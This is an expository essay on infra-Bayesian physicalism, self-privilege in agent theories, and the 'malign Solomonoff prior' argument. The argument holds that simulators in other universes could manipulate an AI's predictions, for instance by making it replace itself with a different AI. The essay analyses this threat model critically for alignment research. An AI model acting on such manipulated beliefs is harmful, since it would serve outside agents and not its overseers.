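Agent 1 favours the first exception over the second by a million bits, and agent 2 favours the second by the same amount, so their log-odds differ by two million bits. This is about the maximum, because each machine needs the text of the other agent's code to imitate the other. Although both agents use hypotheses that describe the world from outside, and may have watched the same video for years, each considers its own camera the more dangerous one to cover. If both agents used U, they would agree that neither camera matters.

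### The argument that a simplicity prior favours simulations

Kosoy worries most about disagreement over whether an agent is living in a simulation. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", meaning that inhabitants of other universes could manipulate the predictions of anyone who uses it. Mark Xu (2020) restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what a person will type next. Programs that make this prediction might simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the entire universe.

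Christiano worries about programs that simulate a different universe. Some universes with short laws may produce intelligent beings who want to influence other worlds. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using a simplicity prior to make an important decision, and then reproduce that person's observations at a location in their own universe that takes few bits to specify. A program that simulates their universe and reads its output from that location would predict the observations as well as the true hypothesis does. Once that person relied on the program, the beings could change its output whenever they chose.

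In Kosoy's version, simulators write the AI's observations into something like electron spins, which are much easier to describe physically than the pixels of a camera. If the shorter bridge rule makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter overall, that hypothesis starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the true one. The AI is then practically certain that it is in a simulation. The simulators might lead it to predict that a disaster will happen unless it replaces itself with a different AI. Observation would eventually refute that prediction, but the AI would already have replaced itself.

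### Objections to the argument

Solomonoff's error bound seems to rule out manipulation by simulators. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that, given enough data, no computable method predicts a computable world better than Solomonoff induction does. Simulators who use their influence to make false predictions therefore lose it. The same reviewer notes that the guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictor's output, because such a world contains an uncomputable process and so is not computable. The danger therefore depends on the setting, particularly on whether other agents respond to the predictions.

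The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, said that the argument had never made sense to him. He raised the problem that the simulators need to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions, although they have less computing power than its user. One reply in the discussion was that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

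In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he became less sceptical of the argument. He had assumed that if Solomonoff induction gives serious weight to a simulation hypothesis, people should too, so there is no real attack. He now accepts that a Solomonoff predictor makes a specific mistake, because its prior includes no expectation that it runs on a computer. Under that prior, its observations could as easily come from the inside of a star. Being in a robot is therefore improbable, and a hypothesis about simulators who care about decision makers seems to explain it. Wyeth compares this to a dualist inferring that God exists from being a conscious creature instead of a rock.

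He still doubts that the attack would succeed in practice. For it to work, the simulators' universe must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because a late moment may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must also have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. Wyeth adds that the decisive moments at which simulators would interfere must be simple to describe. There are few short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. That could take many years, and the possibility of interference might affect its decisions in the meantime.

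Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who had replied to an earlier rebuttal by Wyeth. Wei Dai divides a hypothesis into the laws of physics, the initial conditions and a pointer to the observer. If the simulators' universe has the same laws as the predictor's, and the other two parts are about as long as they are for the original, each simulation has roughly the same weight as the original. A trillion simulations together then outweigh the original by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits, even if no single simulation has a shorter description.

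### What changes for a physicalist agent

In a story in Kosoy's review of Xu's post, the narrator wakes without memories inside a chalk circle, and seven wizards greet the narrator as the Holy One, whom they have summoned to save their world. That world's laws are simple, and a simulation would not explain them any better. But a simulation would explain why the narrator is the Holy One instead of a milkmaid, since simulators would take an interest in whoever makes the important decisions. The milkmaid has much less reason to believe she is in a simulation. Kosoy therefore calls the attack "point-of-view-dependent", so two Cartesian observers of the same world can end up with different beliefs about it.

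A physicalist hypothesis needs no bridge rule, so the simulators can't gain weight by offering a shorter one. The advantage Wei Dai described also disappears, because the bridge transform doesn't count copies.

Simulation hypotheses can still have substantial weight, but Kosoy and Appel expect that they would no longer be overwhelmingly likely, which would make some defences possible. For example, a cautious agent could act only when every hypothesis above some minimum weight supports the action. If the minimum is one billionth of the leading hypothesis's weight, the agent would consider the true hypothesis if it is up to about 30 bits longer than the leading one, but not if it is 100 bits longer.

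If the simulators' laws are shorter than ours, their universe still has an advantage. Kosoy has suggested that it would be rational to believe in simulators if, for instance, their existence explained the exact value of the fine-structure constant. The milkmaid and the Holy One would then have the same reason to believe in them, so this advantage wouldn't make the two disagree. A simulation that contains only the Holy One could still make them disagree. But simulators who want to reproduce a long conversation with the milkmaid may have to compute her replies, and by the physicalist criterion their universe would then run her too.

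David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Christiano's conclusion depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be reached through a more general simulation argument. Kosoy agrees that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little, but she thinks the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough intelligence to reason about other universes. The relevant disagreement is over the Cartesian hypotheses. If Matolcsi's general argument works without them, removing bridge rules solves only part of the problem.

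A Cartesian agent might also learn to reason as a physicalist. Kosoy suggests that one of its hypotheses could be a physicalist agent whose goal is to increase its own weight among the Cartesian agent's hypotheses. She expects two physicalists with the same goals to agree. But physicalists that arose inside different Cartesian agents would have different goals, and she thinks the result could be seriously harmful.

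### Whether a biased machine restores the advantage

On U′, any hypothesis can use the text of G, including hypotheses about simulators. Adding a machine built to run G to the description of a universe takes a million bits on U, but might take 40 on U′. If that universe's laws take as many bits to describe as those of ordinary physics, the weight of this hypothesis relative to ordinary physics rises from almost nothing to about one in a trillion. That is far short of Kosoy's factor of 2^100 in the simulation's favour, because the ordinary hypothesis has no bridge rule for the simulators to shorten.

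The calculation changes if ordinary physics is unlikely to produce the agent. A hypothesis influences a physicalist agent roughly in proportion to its prior weight times the probability that it runs G. Suppose ordinary physics produces G with probability 2^(−140), while the universe with a built-in G runs it for certain, and both give G the same observations. On U′, the universe with a built-in G has 2^(−40) times the prior weight of ordinary physics but 2^140 times the probability of running G. Its influence is therefore 2^100 times as great, the same factor as in Kosoy's illustration. On U, the million extra bits make its influence negligible.

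The biased machine can thus restore the whole advantage, but only if ordinary physics gives G a probability of about 2^(−140) or less. At 2^(−40), the two hypotheses would have equal influence. In a universe large enough to produce G almost certainly, U′ leaves the simulation hypothesis at one in a trillion. Even then, the agent disagrees with an observer who uses U, for whom a universe with G built in has almost no weight. (A designer who assigned the simulation hypothesis to a one-bit program could give it a large advantage in any universe.)

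Simulators could also consider the reference machine when choosing whom to target. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a scenario in which they sample civilizations, find where each one uses Solomonoff induction, and weight these targets by how probable the simulators' own universe is under each target's prior. They would therefore concentrate on agents whose machines give that universe a short description. A designer who assumes the choice of machine is harmless could unknowingly make an agent a more attractive target.

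### Computation as the privileged category

Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism, partly because the name better fits the terminology of academic philosophy. The closest existing views she has found are ontic structural realism, which takes structure to be more basic than individual objects, and Luciano Floridi's information realism, which describes reality in terms of information. She thinks "infra-Bayesian" could mislead readers because the theory combines Bayesian and frequentist ideas, although it does need sets of probabilities. "Formal" indicates that the theory is a mathematical framework as well as a philosophical position.

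The word "physicalism" had also become a problem, because in this theory a description of the physical world has no meaning until someone combines it with beliefs about computable mathematics. Kosoy says one can therefore see the theory as a rejection of physicalism.

Kosoy thinks this emphasis on computation helps agents agree. If an AI's beliefs are about its own sensors and a person's beliefs are about what that person sees, it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to tell the person the truth. She told Filan that computations give the AI and the person a common subject, namely which programs are running and what values they take.

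One can object that the theory no longer privileges a single observer but now privileges computation. Filan asked about a world that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of classical physics, and a world that runs on classical physics and contains a simulation of quantum mechanics. Kosoy confirmed that a physicalist agent's loss function can't really distinguish them. Someone who cares whether a thing is physically real or only simulated cannot express that preference in the theory.

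The theory treats one agent's program like any other, so this is not self-privilege in the sense used here. But it does favour the kind of thing that an agent is, since the theory identifies every agent with a program. Even a proof of Kosoy's agreement conjecture would not answer the objection, because the conjecture concerns physicalist agents, who already accept that computations are what matters. An agent that considers physical matter more basic could share their evidence and reference machine, make the same predictions about everything it will observe, and still deny that a simulated city has any inhabitants.

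## Whether self-privilege is removed or relocated

Self-privilege can enter a theory through the content of its hypotheses, their weights or its decision rule, so whether infra-Bayesian physicalism removes it depends on which of these one examines.

A hypothesis has privileged content if it describes the world in terms of one agent's actions and observations. A prior has privileged weights if it makes statements about one agent shorter than similar statements about other agents, as happens on U′, the reference machine with G built in. A decision rule (here including the loss function) is privileged if it picks out one agent's outputs or experiences. An agent can have one kind of privilege without the others.

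| Agent | Content of hypotheses | Weights | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Privileged: every hypothesis predicts one agent's percepts | Privileged: exceptions tied to its sensors are short | Privileged: it ranks its own actions |
| Physicalist agent on U, with a complex G | Impartial | Almost impartial | Privileged: G marks the outputs it chooses |
| Physicalist agent on U′ | Impartial | Privileged | Privileged |
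| Transcartesian agent | Privileged, in favour of the user | Privileged, in favour of the user | Privileged, in favour of the agent |

### Translating a Cartesian hypothesis

The main evidence that self-privilege is relocated comes from Kosoy and Appel themselves, who show how closely the Cartesian and physicalist frameworks correspond. Their translation of Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones can be applied to the world in which a coin decides whether the agent enters a red or a green room.

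The four complete histories are red-left, red-right, green-left and green-right. If each has a weight of 1/2, the weights add up to 2, but any one policy is compatible with only two of the histories, so the probabilities add up to 1 under each policy. Every Cartesian environment without Knightian uncertainty has this form, a single list of weights where the policy determines which ones apply.

Kosoy and Appel construct a physicalist hypothesis by using the four histories as physical states and the four policies as computational universes, with complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy. The state red-left has a weight of 1/2 under both LR (left for red, right for green) and LL (left for both). Substituting one policy for the other therefore passes the test in the bridge transform, and both policies remain possible in that state. The world runs G on red, where these policies agree, but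 need not run it on green, where they differ. With the losses from the earlier example, LR has an expected loss of 0.25 in both frameworks. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two frameworks give the same expected loss for every policy and every selfish loss function, including when the Cartesian hypothesis is a set of environments.

The proof requires that the environment not depend on what the agent would have done in the other room. If a machine in the red room also ran G on "green" and displayed the answer, a state in which the display shows "right" would be impossible under LL. The substitution would then fail, and G would count as running on "green" too.

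Another version of the result covers agents with a computer. The computational universe has two parts, the agent's policy and the outputs of all other programs, and Kosoy and Appel assume the two are not entangled. Under the hypothesis, the belief about the other programs must be the same whatever the policy, and every policy must remain possible whatever those programs output. The computer's answers must also be correct. The bridge transform may not determine which other programs run, but this doesn't affect a selfish loss, which depends only on where G runs.

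The assumption rules out a computer that simulates the agent. Suppose the real room is red, the computer runs G on "green", and the policy is to lift the right hand in both cases. The Cartesian loss is 0.6, which comes from the real room. The physicalist loss is 0.3, because the simulated agent is better off and a selfish physicalist counts only its best-off copy.

### What a translation costs

The coin example is easy to translate because its only programs are those that run G. A realistic set R contains far more programs, so a translated hypothesis has to include the text of G to specify which of them compute the agent's policy. A short fingerprint of G isn't enough, because it could only pick out the machine running G from machines the hypothesis already describes, and the translated hypothesis describes none.

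The reverse translation, which Kosoy and Appel concede is possible for a selfish agent, also needs G. To predict observations, the Cartesian agent's prior has to apply the bridge transform to each physicalist hypothesis and find the histories in which the world runs G.

If a hypothesis predicts several copies of the agent, the Cartesian prior must also contain the agent's loss function. In the world with both rooms, an agent that would lift its left hand in the red room and its right hand in the green room (LR) has a loss of 0.2 in the red room and 0.3 in the green room, so the red room counts. If it would lift its right hand in both rooms, the losses are 0.6 and 0.3, so the green room counts. The colour that the agent sees in the equivalent Cartesian hypothesis therefore depends on what it would do in each room.

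If G is a million bits long, either translation adds about a million bits, plus a conversion program of fixed length. Kosoy and Appel argue that any highly intelligent agent faces a large penalty of this kind. They measure intelligence by how rarely a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent. If simpler policies are more likely to be drawn, the agent's policy has probability at least about 2^(−K_U(G)), so the agent can score at most about K_U(G) bits. A high score therefore requires complex code. They add that the argument may not apply when computation is limited, because an intelligent agent's code could then be simple. In that case, they suspect a similar penalty could come from the number of environment states the Cartesian version needs.

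For a Cartesian agent, G would be a very long bridge rule. With the earlier figures, such an agent can describe ordinary physics and its own sensors in 6,000 bits. If it located itself by its code instead, it would need about 1,001,000 bits. A physicalist hypothesis needs only 1,000 bits and a general rule linking physical processes to programs, because the designer supplies G separately and its length doesn't count. Of all the theory's features, this one best supports the charge of relocation, because the agent still needs a large amount of information to find itself, but that information is no longer in the hypotheses.

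Kosoy also told Filan that a Cartesian agent might discover physicalism by itself, as one of the hypotheses in its prior, and behave as a physicalist from then on. AIXI couldn't do this because it has no finite code to put in such a hypothesis, but an agent might if it had a computer that could run a short version of the agent's code. Kosoy said that she and Appel were still a little confused about this, and that starting out as a physicalist would still have some advantages. Even if starting that way made no practical difference, she thought the theory would be needed for analysis, since the agent would end up with a hypothesis very different from the one its designer expected.

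### How the reference machine can make an agent more Cartesian

Translation takes many bits only on a machine that doesn't already contain G. On U′ it takes few, so the two frameworks could come close to the rough equivalence that Kosoy and Appel suggested. A machine could also have only the first 600,000 bits of G built in. Translation would then take about 400,000 bits if the rest of G has no shorter description.

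The next table compares two ways of stating ordinary physics to a physicalist agent. It leaves out short conversion programs and the general rule linking physical processes to programs.

| Reference machine | Bits in physicalist form | Bits when translated from Cartesian form |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1,000 | 1,006,000 |
| U′ | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| U′ with the bridge rule also built in | 1,000 | 1,000 |

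The difference on U′ is the bridge rule, since the text of G doesn't reveal where the camera is or how its pixels respond to light. An engineer could remove most of this difference by also building the hardware specifications into the machine. An exception for an all-black image would then add about 10 bits, as before, to a translated hypothesis of competitive length, and the covered-camera error would return at nearly its original strength of one in a thousand.

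The choice of machine alone can therefore make a physicalist agent reason much like a Cartesian one, but a machine that contains only G may not be enough. Conversely, a computable Cartesian agent whose machine contains its code can state physicalist hypotheses with few extra bits, which is the use Kosoy and Appel had in mind.

### The relocation argument

Nobody appears to have published the case for relocation as a complete argument. The following is a reconstruction that relies largely on what Kosoy and Appel concede:

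1. A theory contains self-privilege if its hypotheses, prior or decision rule treat the agent's own vantage point as special.
2. Every physicalist agent uses G to determine which outputs it controls, and a selfish one also uses G to determine which experiences count.
3. A selfish physicalist agent ranks policies exactly as some Cartesian agent does whose prior contains G.
4. If two agents rank all policies in the same way, they have the same self-privilege.
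5. Physicalism has therefore moved self-privilege from the bridge rules to G and has not removed it.

Premise 1 defines self-privilege broadly. Any theory of how an agent should act must refer to that agent's options, so every such theory has self-privilege in this sense. The conclusion matters only if the remaining self-privilege causes some of the harm that the bridge rules caused.

Premise 2 follows from how Kosoy and Appel define the counterfactual and the selfish loss. It leaves out another role of G, since the designer has to include G's outputs in R before anyone can write a hypothesis.

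Premise 3 applies only to selfish agents. An agent that wants Alice to be happy cares about a program whose output it may never observe, whereas a Cartesian loss function depends only on the agent's own history. With ordinary probabilities, one could assign each history the expected loss given that history. The loss function would then contain a theory of the world, so changing the agent's beliefs would require changing its stated goals too.

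Premise 4 is the weakest. Ranking policies the same way is a symmetrical relation, so if it guarantees equal privilege, one could equally conclude that the Cartesian counterpart is as impartial as the physicalist agent. This is roughly true in the covered-camera case, because the counterpart has to reproduce the physicalist agent's choices. On U, it must therefore give the exception for G a relative weight of 2^(−1,000,040), even though its hypotheses, like AIXI's, predict one agent's percepts. Cartesian form is therefore not enough to produce the error unless the prior also makes exceptions tied to the agent's sensors short to describe.

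Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the decision rule still refers to G. To show that the old harm returns, a critic would have to show that G also affects the prior. This happens on U′, and it can happen through a badly chosen R, but the definition of the bridge transform does not require it.

### Replies to the charge

A defender of physicalism can answer that every agent must identify itself to act. A chess program may evaluate positions by the same rules for both colours, but it can't choose a move unless its own colour is specified. This justifies using G to evaluate policies, but not a selfish loss function, since an agent can act for the sake of others. Nor does it explain why the agent should identify itself by one exact program, when a designer could have used a location or a group of similar programs.

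Another reply is that the same scheme serves every agent. If we replace G with a different agent's code, the same definitions determine what that agent should do. But a rule can apply equally to all agents and still lead each of them to favour itself. AIXI also passes this test, because its definition mentions no particular agent. In *Law without law*, Müller likewise says that everybody can use his postulates, even though the postulates take the observer's own state as basic. The advice to build one's own code into the reference machine is the same for everyone too, yet two agents that follow it will each consider their own camera the more dangerous one to cover.

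The most convincing reply is that a designation outside the hypotheses does not distort them. The length of G doesn't change how the hypotheses rank. G does affect how much influence each hypothesis has, but only because the agent counts its own existence as evidence, as Kosoy intended.

This reply assumes that the prior has no access to G, which may be hard to ensure in a real system. To evaluate policies, the agent reconstructs its own text by quining and may keep that text in the same memory it uses to search for hypotheses. If the search can copy from this memory without adding to a hypothesis's measured length, the agent is in effect using U′, even if its designer specified a different machine.

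### Müller's observer-first theory

Müller doesn't accept that a theory should avoid giving the observer a special place. *Law without law* starts from an "observer state", a string of bits containing everything an observer remembers or perceives, consciously or not. The theory doesn't assume a world around the observer. Its only law gives the chance that the next bit will be 0 or 1. These chances come from Solomonoff's prior, normalized to add up to 1. Müller regards them as chances in nature, not as beliefs. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

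An apparent physical world then follows from a theorem in *Realism about the external world*, which Müller wrote with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a critic of his view. Take any computable world and a computable rule that locates one observer's bits in it, and let K be the length of the shortest program that produces the resulting probabilities. With a probability of at least 2^(−K), the observer's chances converge to those that the world implies. Simpler worlds therefore have a higher guaranteed probability.

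But the rule that locates the observer is a bridge rule, and it adds to K. With the earlier figures, K is 6,000 bits rather than 1,000, and an exception for all-black input adds only about 10 more. So on a given machine, the exception might have a real chance of coming true, whereas Kosoy would see only a mistake in the agent's reasoning. Müller doesn't have to accept this consequence, because his predictions must hold on every universal machine.

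He treats encodings impartially in the same way. Suppose someone re-encodes all observer states, for example by swapping 0s and 1s. If the change is computable in both directions and preserves the order in which the observer acquired the bits, it turns each universal machine's prior into the prior of another universal machine. The set of all such priors stays the same, and so do the predictions. But the set stays the same only because it includes the prior of every universal machine, however biased.

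A theorem about regularities has a similar limitation. Suppose a computer can check whether a pattern holds, and the pattern can always continue for another step. The longer the pattern has held, the closer the chance of a break at the next step gets to zero, and these chances have a finite sum over all steps. However, one can define a second pattern that matches the first up to step N and then reverses. The observer's record supports both equally until that step, and the theorem alone doesn't determine which will continue.

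Müller's result shows that a theory can start from the observer and still lead to a largely shared world. He compares the chances of what a friend will experience with the chances that an onlooker would calculate from the apparent physical world. The two converge as the friend's state accumulates information, and they are already close if that state is much more complex than the shortest program describing how it evolves. When this condition fails, the friend's own chances can differ from what the onlooker sees happening to the friend, a case Müller calls a "probabilistic zombie". The result concerns chances rather than beliefs, so it doesn't prove Kosoy's agreement conjecture.

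Müller and Kosoy also partly agree about copies, since neither gives weight to how many there are. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), Müller holds that an observer with many identical copies is the pattern they share, rather than one copy that doesn't know which it is. He applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form from random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Even if a universe contained vastly more of them than ordinary brains, he argues, an observer should expect life to go on as usual, because a continuation that fits its memories is more compressible than sudden chaos.

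The two theories differ when copies later see different things. In the world with both a red and a green room, a physicalist hypothesis has G running on both inputs and does not assign a probability to seeing red rather than green. Müller considers it absurd that nothing could be said about what an observer should expect in such a case. His theory gives the more compressible continuation a higher probability, although the exact value depends on the machine.

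They also differ on the end of an agent's existence. Under the original physicalist theory, the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent is a world that stops running G. In an updated version of his article, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller concludes that shutting down a simulation does not generally end the existence of those inside it. In his theory, an observer's next state depends on its current state, not on whether a computer continues to run.

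McQueen objects that Müller never makes clear whose chances these are. If selves exist in addition to observer states and jump from one state to another, a family member could jump to an improbable state mid-conversation and leave a mindless shell behind. If selves are only bundles of connected states, something has to connect the states, and McQueen argues that this requires a physical world. Müller replies that his theory needs only states, and that physicists use quantum mechanics successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

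A physicalist agent can answer McQueen's question, at least for its own case. Two experiences belong to the same agent if the world runs G on both and one history continues the other. Critics can call this reference to G a remnant of self-privilege, but it settles a question that Müller's theory leaves open.
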